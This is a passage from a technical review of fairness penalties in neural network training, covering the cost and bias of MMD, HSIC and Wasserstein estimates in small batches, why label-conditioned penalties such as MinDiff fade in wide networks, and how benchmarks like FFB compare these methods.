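The computation an adversary needs grows only in proportion to the batch size, but each update requires a pass through a second network. An adversary that takes one score as input and has two hidden layers of 64 units has about 4,400 weights. Updating it once on 256 people takes nearly 7 million operations, about ten times as many as computing the kernel values. By the same count, the adversary needs less computation than the kernel values only for batches of more than about 2,600 people. A neural HGR estimator trains two such networks, and both methods may need to update their networks several times for each update of the main network.

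The Wasserstein distance takes less computation than either, because most of the work is sorting the scores, and sorting 256 of them takes around 2,000 comparisons. Energy distance depends only on the two cumulative distributions, so it can also be computed from sorted scores. This avoids the quadratic memory use that Rychener and colleagues report for their energy-distance penalty.

Wasserstein penalties take a lot of time and memory to compute without this shortcut. Rychener and colleagues tested one baseline that uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which approximates the distance by repeatedly rescaling a matrix of all pairs between the groups. The baseline processed the whole training set at every step. On COMPAS it took 2,299 seconds, compared with 10 for the energy-distance penalty, and on Adult it ran out of memory on a computer with 32 GB.

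Grids fail instead because they grow exponentially with the number of attributes. The GDP estimator computes the average prediction at each point of a grid with 18 values per attribute, so two attributes need 324 points. A July 2026 calculation in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* found that the ten attributes in Communities and Crime would need 18¹⁰, or 3.57 trillion, points. Storing the ten coordinates of every point for each member of a batch of 200 would take about 28.6 petabytes.

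Even GDP*, which compresses the ten attributes into two, took a median of 111 seconds to train, longer than any other method timed in the paper. The compression kept only 64% of the attributes' variance on average. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel would need 40,000 pairwise attribute similarities for a batch of 200 people, whether each person has one attribute or ten.

### Cheaper approximations

Random features replace the Gaussian kernel's infinite list of features with sines and cosines of the score at randomly chosen frequencies. With 500 frequencies, each person has 1,000 features, so storing the features for 100,000 people takes 400 MB, compared with 40 GB for all the pairwise kernel values. The typical error in a single kernel value is then at most about 0.03, and halving it takes four times as many frequencies. A finite list of features also loses the characteristic property, so some differences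 between groups become undetectable. Drawing new frequencies at each step prevents the network from exploiting the same undetectable differences throughout training, but adds noise. Random features save nothing for a batch of 256, because 1,000 features per person take more computation than 256 comparisons.

The Nyström method compares each person with a small set of people, called landmarks, and estimates the remaining similarities from those comparisons. With 500 landmarks, the comparisons for 100,000 people need 200 MB. The estimates are least accurate for people who differ from all the landmarks. A random draw of 500 landmarks would include only about five people from a group that makes up 1% of the data, so the approximation may be worst for the group that most needs an accurate estimate. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* mentions both approximations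 as ways to make a Gaussian kernel practical to compute, but says they would need tuning and does not test them.

Other estimators keep the exact kernel but skip most of the pairs. A block estimator divides the batch into blocks, computes the unbiased MMD² in each and averages the results. The linear-time estimator that Gretton and colleagues describe skips the most pairs, using each person in only one set of four, two from each group.

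To compare them, suppose two groups of 128 people have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 0.2. The groups have the same distribution, so the true MMD² is zero, and the last column shows how far a typical estimate is from zero.

| Estimator | Kernel evaluations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 65,536 | 0.008 |
| Eight blocks, with 16 people per group in each | 8,192 | 0.023 |
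| Linear-time | 256 | 0.089 |

The block estimator needs an eighth of the computation of the full estimator but is nearly three times as noisy. The linear-time estimator is more than ten times as noisy as the full one. These faster estimators make sense for very large batches, but at a batch size of 256 the full calculation already takes little compute, and the penalty weight multiplies any noise in the gradient.

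### Small batches overstate the difference

The simple estimate of MMD², which includes self-comparisons, is too high on average, as in the earlier four-person example. To find out by how much, let κ be the average similarity between two different people drawn at random from the same distribution. In a group of m people, m of the m² comparisons are self-comparisons with a value of 1, and the rest average κ, so the average within the group is κ + (1 − κ)/m. If the second group has n people and the same distribution, the between-group average is κ. Substituting these into the formula gives

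average estimate = (1 − κ)(1/m + 1/n)

when the true value is zero. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.2, κ is 0.42. The table also shows the noise in the unbiased estimator and the average Wasserstein distance, whose true value is zero too.

| People in each group | Simple MMD², average | Unbiased MMD², standard deviation | Wasserstein distance, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
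| 5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.062 |

With ten people per group, the simple estimate averages 0.12 even though the groups do not differ, which is more than the MMD² of 0.08 produced by a real 20-point gap within one class in the previous section's example. The unbiased estimator is right on average, but a single estimate is typically off by about as much as the simple estimate's bias. The Wasserstein distance falls more slowly as group size increases. *Fairness Through Matching* (Kim, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the error in matching the two groups' scores as proportional to 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many people.

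This bias depends on the network through κ, so it changes the gradient, which a constant bias would not do. If the network squeezed everyone's scores into the range from 0.25 to 0.75, κ would rise to 0.68, and the average estimate for two people per group would fall from 0.58 to 0.32. Fairness would not improve, because the groups were identical both before and after the change. Training on the simple estimate therefore pushes the network to bunch scores together, which can make its predictions less informative.

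Rychener and colleagues prove that batches overstate integral probability metrics on average. Each of these distances is the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function in a given class can produce. Examples include MMD, the Wasserstein distance and the largest decision gap at any threshold. In each batch, the function that produces the largest difference also fits that batch's random differences, so the average over batches is at least as large as the population distance. When the two groups have the same distribution, the average is strictly larger unless everyone has the same score.

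### Unbiased gradients

Rychener and colleagues show how to remove the bias from the gradient of squared MMD, starting with the unbiased estimator, which needs at least two people from each group. A fixed-size batch drawn from a stream of people may include fewer, so their method keeps drawing until the batch reaches its target size and has at least two people from each group.

This rule biases the prediction loss, because a batch that exceeds its target size always ends with a member of the scarcer group. Suppose the target is 50 and the second woman is the 80th person drawn. The method then gives each of the two women half the weight of each of the 78 men, so the women together count as one person. The paper proves that this weighting makes the gradient of the whole objective unbiased.

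The correction was tested on an artificial regression problem in which the relationship to be learned changed after every 2,000 people. With a target of four people per batch, the uncorrected version's test loss stopped improving after about 500 people, at a relatively high level. With batches of 50, the uncorrected version learned slowly but was still improving after 4,000 people. The corrected version learned quickly and reached a low loss with batches of four.

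In a second test, a network predicted from survey data whether people had ever used heroin, with race as the sensitive attribute. Without a penalty, the network was at least 80% accurate, and the largest gap at any threshold was about 20 points. The penalty reduced the gap and lowered accuracy slightly. Results depended heavily on batch size with the uncorrected version of the penalty, but hardly at all with the corrected version. The training set had only 1,413 people and the network was small, so the experiment does not show how much the correction matters for large networks.

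When the whole dataset is available in advance, a simpler method is to sample each group separately and fill every batch with a fixed number of people from each, in proportion to the groups' shares of the data. The gradient is then unbiased without reweighting, as long as the batch is large enough to include at least two people from the smaller group.

### One blond man per batch

Label-conditioned penalties make this requirement much harder to meet, because they need two people in every combination of group and class. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA test images that Mao and colleagues used. At that rate, a random batch of 128 contains 1.15 blond men on average.

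| Batch size | No blond men | Exactly one | Fewer than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31% | 37% | 68% |
| 256 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| 512 | 1% | 5% | 5% |

About two in three batches of 128 images contain fewer than two blond men, too few for the unbiased estimator to compare them with blond women. Drawing images until each batch had two blond men would raise the average batch size from 128 to about 238.

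The simple estimator can still be computed when a batch contains one blond man, but its value is misleading because it treats his score as the whole distribution for blond men. The penalty then pulls his score towards where blond women's scores are most concentrated, even if the two groups have identical distributions overall. Over many batches, this narrows the spread of blond men's scores. HSIC reduces the effect by giving little weight to a group with one member, but this also weakens the penalty on real differences between groups.

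A larger batch is the simplest remedy. When Rychener and colleagues switched from demographic parity to equal opportunity, they raised the batch size from 128 to 512 on their two smaller classification datasets to get enough people with a positive label. On CelebA, a batch would need about 1,100 images to include ten blond men on average. At that size, an image network would need far more memory to process the images than to store the kernel matrix.

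Stratified batches instead contain a fixed number of people from each combination, such as 32 from each of the four on CelebA. Blond men make up 25% of the batch instead of 0.9%, so each has about 28 times as much weight in the prediction loss. The network trains on data in which hair colour and sex are unrelated, which can help fairness but makes its scores poor estimates of real frequencies. Multiplying each person's loss by the ratio of their combination's real share to its share of the batch restores the original weighting. However, the network still processes the same few images of blond men more often, which gives it more opportunity to memorise them.

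Drawing separate batches for the penalty does not change the prediction loss. The program computes the loss on an ordinary random batch and the penalty on a second batch with enough people from each combination. If both batches have 128 images, this doubles the computation needed to run the network. The rare images still repeat, but only in the penalty. MinDiff's results also depend on batch size, as the next section describes.

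A program can also store scores from earlier batches and compare new scores with them. Storing 500 scores for each combination, such as blond men, takes almost no memory and no extra passes through the network. However, the stored scores come from earlier versions of the network, so when the network is changing quickly, part of the measured difference reflects those changes. The gradient also passes only through the current scores. If only one of the 500 scores for blond men is current, it has 1/500 of the influence on their average, so the penalty affects their scores much less than it would if the average used only current scores. A larger penalty weight could compensate, but the combinations have different numbers of current scores and would need different weights.

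### Minimising the power of a test

An MMD² estimate of 0.1 could reflect a real difference between groups or just noise from a small batch. Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, therefore penalise a statistical test's power to tell the groups apart, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. Their method trains hidden features so that an MMD test has low power to distinguish the sensitive groups and high power to distinguish the true classes, and it adds an ordinary classification loss.

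The usual MMD test needs a threshold above which a difference counts as significant. Finding it requires shuffling people between the groups many times and recomputing the estimate each time, which takes perhaps a hundred times as many matrix-vector multiplications as computing the estimate once. The test also worked poorly in training. The threshold and the estimate came from the same people and were strongly related, and the power of the test on the sensitive attribute rarely fell below about 0.5. Computing the two from different people helped but halved the effective batch size.

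A block test avoids the shuffling. An average over many independent blocks is approximately normally distributed, so the threshold follows from a formula. With b blocks, the power is approximately

Φ( √b × MMD² / √V − t )

Here V is the variance of the estimate from one block, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and t is 1.64 for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. With 16 blocks, the power is 64% if MMD² is half the standard deviation √V, and 11% if it is a tenth of √V. Deka and Sutherland estimate MMD² and V from all the pairs in a batch of 64, without dividing it into blocks, and put them into this formula. This gives them the block test's simple threshold without its extra noise.

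This penalty's gradient is weakest when the difference between the groups is largest, because the curve Φ is almost flat when the groups are very easy to tell apart. Deka and Sutherland prove that the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation has no unbiased estimator, so the correction by Rychener and colleagues cannot be extended to it. Their ablation suggests that using the power matters, since minimising the ratio directly produced features that were perfectly fair but predicted the true label no better than chance.

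On Adult, the label-conditioned version of MMD-B-Fair had a better combination of accuracy and fairness than four earlier methods. But the test data had equal numbers of men and women and no relationship between sex and income, whereas sex and income were strongly related in the training data. Demographic parity and equalised odds do not conflict in such a test set, so the result may not hold for people like those in the training data. On COMPAS and a health insurance dataset, MMD-B-Fair did about as well as sIPM, an earlier method that also matches hidden features across groups.

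In a more demanding test on the health records, Deka and Sutherland trained features to predict patients' risk of death, with age as the sensitive attribute, and then trained ordinary classifiers on those features to predict five medical conditions. Averaged over the five, the label-conditioned version had a demographic parity gap of 11 points, against 29 for sIPM, and an accuracy of 69.5%, against 71.5%. Training on batches of 64 was therefore enough to produce features that limited the gap on tasks the method had not been trained for.

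## When fairness on the training data does not carry over to new data

A penalty can be estimated accurately in every batch and still leave a gap between groups on new data, because training computes it only on people whose labels the network is also learning. The problem is worst for label-conditioned penalties in large networks. A network that fits every training label makes no training errors in any group, so the penalty is close to zero and stops affecting the weights. On new data the network does make errors, and the error rates can differ between groups.

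### How the penalty switches off

In this example, a network learns to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with an MMD penalty on the difference between blond men's and blond women's scores. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that everyone in a group has the same score and that σ = 0.2. The last column gives the rate at which the penalty changes with the men's logits.

| Stage of training | Blond men | Blond women | MMD² | Gradient |
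|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Later | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| Labels fitted | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

Cross-entropy pushes every blond person's score towards 1, so a network with enough weights reaches the last row with or without the penalty. By then the gradient is about 4,000 times smaller than early in training, and no ordinary penalty weight is large enough to offset this. The training set has only 1,387 photographs of blond men, so the network may have reached high scores on them by memorising them. This does not help it recognise other blond men, so the gap remains on new data.

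The same applies to any label-conditioned measure computed on scores, including HSIC. A penalty on logits might stay active for longer, because scores of 0.997 and 0.999 correspond to clearly different logits, 5.8 and 6.9.

A demographic parity penalty does not fall to zero in this way, because fitting the labels does not satisfy demographic parity. In the CelebA training set, 24.2% of women and 2.0% of men are blond. A network that fits every label therefore has a demographic parity gap of 22 percentage points and a marginal MMD² of about 2 × 0.222² = 0.10, so the penalty still conflicts with the prediction loss. The penalty would be zero for such a network only if the base rates were equal.

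### MinDiff in networks of increasing width

In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022), Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues tested MinDiff, the label-conditioned MMD penalty described earlier, in networks of many widths. They applied it to examples with a positive label, so the gap below is the difference in false negative rates. They used penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and averaged ten runs for each setting.

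The Waterbirds model was a logistic regression trained on 4,795 images. Its inputs were between 10 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. The CelebA model was a whole ResNet-18 trained to recognise blond hair, with between 1 and 64 channels in its first block. The models could fit all their training labels once they had about 400 combinations on Waterbirds or 11 channels on CelebA.

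A larger penalty weight substantially reduced the gap in the narrower Waterbirds networks, with little loss of accuracy, but had no visible effect on the gap or accuracy in the wider ones. The CelebA results follow, with gaps in percentage points.

| Width | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
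| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 19 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

Only the reduction at width 5 is clearly larger than the noise, and even there the 95% confidence interval for the penalised gap extends about 6 points either way. The effect had mostly disappeared by width 9, before the networks could fit all the labels, so it seems to fade gradually. The training curves support the proposed mechanism. In a wide network, the prediction loss and the gap on the training data both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, while in a narrow network the training gap stayed above zero.

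In the paper's experiments, using batches of 8 or 32 instead of 128 helped MinDiff only at widths close to the point where networks begin to fit all the labels. It made no noticeable difference to much narrower or much wider networks. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, which moves that point to a slightly larger width and so extends the range of widths in which MinDiff works. This effect is narrower than the abstract's claim that MinDiff is very sensitive to batch size in small networks.

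### Weight decay, early stopping and flooding

If the penalty stops working because the network fits its training data perfectly, preventing a perfect fit should restore it. Veldanda and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data starts to rise.
- Flooding replaces the prediction loss, L, with |L − b| + b, so that training raises the loss whenever it falls below the floor, b.

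They compared the results after choosing a separate threshold for each group to keep the gap on validation data to at most 10 points. The table gives the test error on CelebA, in per cent, with λ = 1.5 wherever MinDiff is used.

| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No MinDiff | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff alone | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weight decay 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
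| MinDiff, weight decay 0.1 | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

Flooding and early stopping lowered the error by more than a percentage point in the widest network. The stronger weight decay helped at width 19 but hurt at width 64. Early stopping used only the prediction loss as its signal. Adding the MinDiff penalty to that signal brought the error at width 64 to 6.80%, worse than with no early stopping. On Waterbirds, flooding helped little, while early stopping and weight decay worked well.

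It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to MinDiff, because the tables include no network with flooding or early stopping but without MinDiff. The widest network with flooding had a lower error under the 10-point limit (4.67%) than the plain network had with no limit (4.99%), which suggests that flooding improved accuracy in general. There is some evidence that the penalty also contributed, since raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 with early stopping at width 64 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. The same change made little difference with flooding.

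### Group labels for fewer than 50 people

The penalty vanishes if the network fits just the people whose group is known, and there may be few of them. In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on Adult. The prediction loss used all the training data, but the MinDiff penalty used a random 0.1% of it, fewer than 50 people.

During training, the gap in false positive rates quickly vanished among the people whose group labels the penalty could use, but it kept growing on the test set. When the penalty could use everyone's group label, both gaps stayed low. This experiment isolates overfitting to the penalty better than the CelebA experiment does, because the network was the same size in both conditions and only the number of group labels changed.

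Stopping early limited the overfitting but also ended training before the network had fully learned the main task. Even at the best stopping point, MinDiff did no better than a crude alternative that uses an unpenalised model's decisions for a random share of people and gives everyone else the favourable decision. Ţifrea and colleagues had more success with a form of post-processing, in which they froze a trained model and used the penalty only to learn a small correction to its logits. They also cite earlier experiments where 10% of the data had group labels and the penalties did not collapse in this way, so the number of labelled people seems to matter more than whether the labels are complete.

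### Other fairness terms in large networks

Overfitting also affects penalties that do not use kernels. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues fine-tuned a large image network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured fairness by the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

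| Penalty | Gap, training | Gap, validation | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss in both groups | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data, but the results that suggest this come from a test set of only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the equalised-odds penalty left the AUC gap unchanged and the demographic parity penalty widened it by 0.004. The penalties didn't help, but the evidence that they did harm is weak. The penalties also target rates of positive decisions and errors, which can become more equal without any change in the AUC gap.

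The equal-loss penalty narrowed the gap between the sexes on the test data. For one condition, lung consolidation, the gap fell from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew.

Computing the penalty on held-out images, whose labels the network had not fitted, did not avoid the problem here. The test gaps were between 0.054 and 0.091, all larger than without a penalty. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the held-out images too, since training used them repeatedly to adjust the weights.

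### Retraining only the last layer

Mao and colleagues responded to these results with a simpler remedy. They train a network without a fairness term, freeze everything except its last layer, and retrain that layer with a fairness penalty, using data with equal numbers of examples from each combination of group and class. The penalty compares average scores rather than whole distributions. Their results for blond hair in CelebA are averages over 20 runs, given in percentage points and per cent.

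| Method | Equalised-odds gap, training | Equalised-odds gap, test | Weighted accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4 |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8 |
| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2 |

The first row shows the most extreme case of the vanishing penalty, with a perfect training score and a 50-point gap on the test set. The combined method cut that gap by almost four-fifths and lowered accuracy by about two points. On UTKFace, it reduced the test gap from 14.1 to 2.6 points.

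The method assumes that ordinary training already gives the network the features it needs. To check this, Mao and colleagues cut the hair out of CelebA photographs, retrained the last layer on 428 of these cut-outs and tested it on 28,872 others. The lowest accuracy for any combination was 86%, compared with 27% for the original network on ordinary test photographs. However, the cut-outs came from photographs in the original training set, so memorisation could explain part of the improvement.

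Mao and colleagues argue that a single layer has too little capacity to overfit the penalty, but that depends on how many features it receives. In the Waterbirds experiment, Veldanda and colleagues also trained only a final layer on fixed features, and MinDiff still failed once that layer was wide enough to fit every label. Mao and colleagues also found that retraining other blocks, except the input layer, worked even though some of those blocks have millions of weights, so the balanced data probably matter as well as the limited capacity.

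*FIFA* (2022) instead uses margins, the distances between training examples and the decision boundary. It made fairness carry over better to new data in both small and large models, but Mao and colleagues describe it as needing much more computation than ordinary training.

### Demographic parity penalties can overfit too

A marginal penalty stays active when the network fits the labels, but the network can still satisfy it by memorising which training examples to score higher or lower. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the fairness gap on training data with the gap on new data. On COMPAS, networks with and without marginal penalties had larger gaps on new data, especially when the training set was small. Some penalties doubled the difference between the two gaps.

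They also prove limits on how large it can be. For demographic parity, one limit is proportional to

√n × (1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)) × √I

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups, n is their total, and I is the mutual information between the network's weights and the training data, which is larger when the network memorises more. With 1,000 people and the same I, the limit is 2.7 times as large when the groups have 900 and 100 members as when each has 500. For equalised odds, the smallest combination of group and class determines the limit. This condition is much harder to meet on a dataset like CelebA.

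For this reason, Laakom and colleagues drew half of every batch from each group. The table gives their test gaps by sex on COMPAS, in percentage points, for training sets of 250 and 2,500 people.

| Penalty | 250, ordinary | 250, balanced | 2,500, ordinary | 2,500, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| HSIC | 10.1 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| Prejudice Remover | 12.8 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 |

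Balanced batches helped every penalty, but better generalisation may not be the main reason for HSIC. With ordinary batches, the HSIC gap hardly changed as the training set grew, whereas a gap caused by overfitting should shrink. The HSIC penalty contains the factor p²(1 − p)², where p is the proportion of women in the batch. Women are about a fifth of the defendants in COMPAS, so balancing the batches makes the penalty about two and a half times as large for the same difference between the sexes. A larger penalty weight might have achieved some of the same improvement. The penalty on average scores has no such factor and also improved, so less noisy estimates for the smaller group probably helped too.

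### Pretrained models

Fine-tuning a pretrained model can also make it look fair on the training data when it is not fair on new data. In *FairTune*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a vision transformer on a small set of eye images. The model ranked the training images almost perfectly for both groups, and a gap between the groups appeared only on the validation images. To reduce this gap, they search for which of the model's 36 components to fine-tune, choosing the combination with the highest validation AUC for the worst-served group.

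Across 14 combinations of medical dataset and attribute, this raised the worst group's average AUC from 76.7% to 83.1% and reduced the gap from 4.6 to 3.6 points. Fine-tuning fewer weights was not enough by itself, since updating only the attention layers or only the normalisation layers left larger gaps (5.7 and 6.4 points) than updating everything. The search also took 48 hours of GPU time on one dataset, compared with 14 for a well-tuned version of ordinary fine-tuning.

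*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) describes a distribution-matching penalty that failed in a different way. CLIP is a pretrained model that scores how well an image matches a text. FairCLIP fine-tunes it with a penalty on the distance between each group's distribution of matching scores and the overall distribution, measured with the Sinkhorn approximation to the Wasserstein distance. Bakker and colleagues repeated the original experiments on 10,000 eye scans with clinical notes. The penalty reduced the distances, but it improved neither fairness nor accuracy when the model diagnosed glaucoma. Replacing the Sinkhorn distance with MMD made no difference.

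A vanishing penalty is probably not the cause here. FairCLIP compares groups on how similar each scan is to its own clinical note, but the diagnosis depends on whether the scan is closer to "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". Matching the groups on the first kind of score doesn't guarantee that they match on the second. Batches of 32 also contain very few people from the smaller groups, since more than 95% of the patients belong to one ethnic category and a similar share prefer one language.

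It remains uncertain whether MinDiff's failure in wide networks extends to fine-tuning pretrained models, which is how people now usually train image models. Neither Dutt and colleagues nor Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model with a label-conditioned MMD or HSIC penalty.

### When the population changes

A model may also be used on a population that differs from its training data, such as people in another region or a later year. If only the base rates change, and people with a given label in each group keep the same distribution of scores, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same. Equalised odds then carries over, but demographic parity may not.

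In the earlier example with base rates of 60% and 30%, a classifier accepted 45% of each group. Group B had a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 21%. If B's base rate rose to 60%, the same classifier would accept 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 21% = 69% of B and still 45% of A, a parity gap of 24 points. The Adult test of MMD-B-Fair had this kind of shift, which may help explain why the label-conditioned version of the method did well there.

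Neither kind of penalty offers this protection if the relationship between features and labels changes. Mao and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, retrained the last layer on CelebA, and found a test gap of only 6.2 points. They present this as a change in distribution, but the images for retraining and testing both came from CelebA. The experiment therefore shows that features can transfer between datasets, but does not test whether fairness does.

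Cherepanova and colleagues tested a face recognition network in a setting closer to a real change of population, although they used no distribution-matching penalty. The network recognised women less accurately than men, so they modified the training loss to separate women's faces more strongly. On new photographs of people in the training set, the accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training set, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

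## How the penalties compare with each other and with simpler methods

HSIC gave the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the largest benchmark of fairness penalties, but simpler penalties beat it in another comparison. The two comparisons used different measures of fairness, so the results may not conflict.

### What a fair comparison needs

Each penalty weight gives one accuracy and one fairness gap, so varying the weight traces a curve for each method. Suppose method A has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 5 points, and method B has 83% and 3 points. Neither is better on both measures. If a larger weight would bring A to 3 points at 83.5%, then A is better at that gap, but comparing the methods at a single weight each would miss this. Some papers compromise by setting a minimum accuracy and reporting the smallest gap each method reaches above it.

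Methods also need the same amount of tuning for a valid comparison. If a study uses the same data to choose a setting and report its result, and random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best-looking of 15 equally good settings will seem about 3.5 points better than it really is, compared with 2.3 points for the best-looking of five.

Repeated runs matter more for measuring fairness than for measuring accuracy. In the Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB), Han and colleagues trained ordinary networks on COMPAS with ten different seeds and data splits. The standard deviation was 1.1 points for accuracy and 4 points for the equal opportunity gap by race. The gaps from two runs of the same method would therefore differ by about 4.5 points on average.

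Data preparation can also hide differences between methods. Han and colleagues list five papers whose reported accuracy on the Adult dataset ranges from about 68% to 85%, a larger difference than most penalties produce.

Finally, the test has to measure what the method was trained to reduce. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) edited photographs to change a person's apparent sex and counted how often a network's prediction changed. Training the network to give both versions the same prediction cut these changes from 10.3% to 2.5% on CelebA, but the equalised-odds gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. They suggest that the network relied more on hair length, which is related to sex but was meant to be left unchanged by the editing.

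### The Fair Fairness Benchmark

FFB comprises 45,079 training runs on 14 main datasets, which took 14,428 GPU hours. It compares ordinary training with HSIC, the Prejudice Remover, penalties on the difference in average scores, and two adversarial methods, but does not include an MMD penalty. For most methods, there were 14 or 15 penalty weights to choose from, and all methods used the same data preparation and network designs.

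Han and colleagues conclude that HSIC had the best trade-off overall, especially on tabular data. It did less well on images. Adversarial debiasing gave scattered results on tabular data, and raising its weight did not reliably reduce the gap, whereas it did for the other methods. The ranking comes from plots that pool many datasets, with no summary statistic or test of whether the differences exceed chance.

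These plots show accuracy or AUC against two measures of demographic parity: the gap in decisions and the average gap over all thresholds (ABCC). The pooled plots for equalised odds and equal opportunity include only penalties that target those gaps directly. One appendix plot shows HSIC against equalised odds, for the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute. HSIC's first place is therefore not evidence that it does well on equalised odds in general. In some of Liu and colleagues' experiments, marginal HSIC widened the equal opportunity gap.

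The pooling causes another problem because, for each dataset, the plots divide a method's gap by the gap after ordinary training. This ratio is unreliable when the original gap is close to zero. Han and colleagues judged that 7 of 29 combinations of dataset and attribute had too little bias to be useful, and that 3 more had unstable bias. The table shows some of their results after ordinary training, in percentage points, with standard deviations over ten runs.

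| Dataset and attribute | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Mobility, sex | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 | Too little bias |
| ACS Employment, sex | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 10.8 ± 0.2 | Too little bias |
| KDD Census, race | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 6.6 ± 5.8 | Too little bias |
| German Credit, sex | 7.4 ± 4.4 | 14.5 ± 11.6 | Unstable |
| Bank, age | 10.9 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.7 | Unstable |
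| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | 14.2 ± 3.1 | Suitable |

On ACS Mobility, a change in the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 points would look like a doubling. The pooled plots include nine tabular datasets, and the benchmark advises against using three of them for either sex or race.

The results of these comparisons also depend on the fairness criterion. ACS Employment has almost no demographic parity gap between men and women but a stable equalised-odds gap of nearly 11 points, almost all of it in false positive rates. It would be a good dataset for testing label-conditioned penalties.

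The benchmark used the same HSIC weights on every dataset, but the strength of the penalty also depends on how balanced the groups are. In the Bank data, one age group is 38 times the size of the other, which makes HSIC about 98 times smaller than it would be with equal groups. The largest weight, 1,000, therefore has the effect of a weight of about 10 on balanced data, which is below the benchmark's smallest weight of 50. HSIC might have done better on Bank with a wider range of weights.

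Batch size could partly explain the weaker results on images. FFB used batches of 128 for images and up to 4,096 for tabular data, and HSIC estimates are noisier in small batches. Training also lasted only 150 steps. If each step used one batch, an image network was trained on 19,200 photographs, fewer than a tenth of those in CelebA. It could hardly have memorised its training data, so the benchmark does not test the failures that affect large networks after long training. Han and colleagues found no clear relationship between fairness and network size in networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million weights, but this finding has the same limitation.

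They also tested comments from an online toxicity dataset, using a small network on top of fixed text features. Raising the penalty weight did not reduce the demographic parity gap or ABCC, but it did affect the ratio of the groups' positive rates. Adjusting the penalty weight to control fairness worked on tables and images but may not work on text.

### Simpler penalties against HSIC

Buyl and colleagues compared HSIC with penalties that use no kernel. One of these, SmoothMax, penalises a smooth version of the largest percentage gap between any group's average score and the overall average. If men average 0.30, women 0.20 and everyone together 0.25, each group's gap is 20%. For equal opportunity, SmoothMax averages only over people with a positive true label.

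SmoothMax pushes every score in a group up or down in much the same way. A second type, the projection penalty, can adjust each individual's score differently. At each training step, the program searches for the scores closest to the network's own that meet the fairness criterion. It then holds these targets fixed and penalises the KL divergence between them and the network's scores. Ten optimisation steps were enough to approximate the targets reasonably well.

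The experiments used four tabular datasets, a network with three hidden layers, and ten seeds for each setting. On both demographic parity and equal opportunity, the projection penalty had the best trade-off between fairness and AUC, followed by SmoothMax. HSIC, the Prejudice Remover and an adversarial method did worse.

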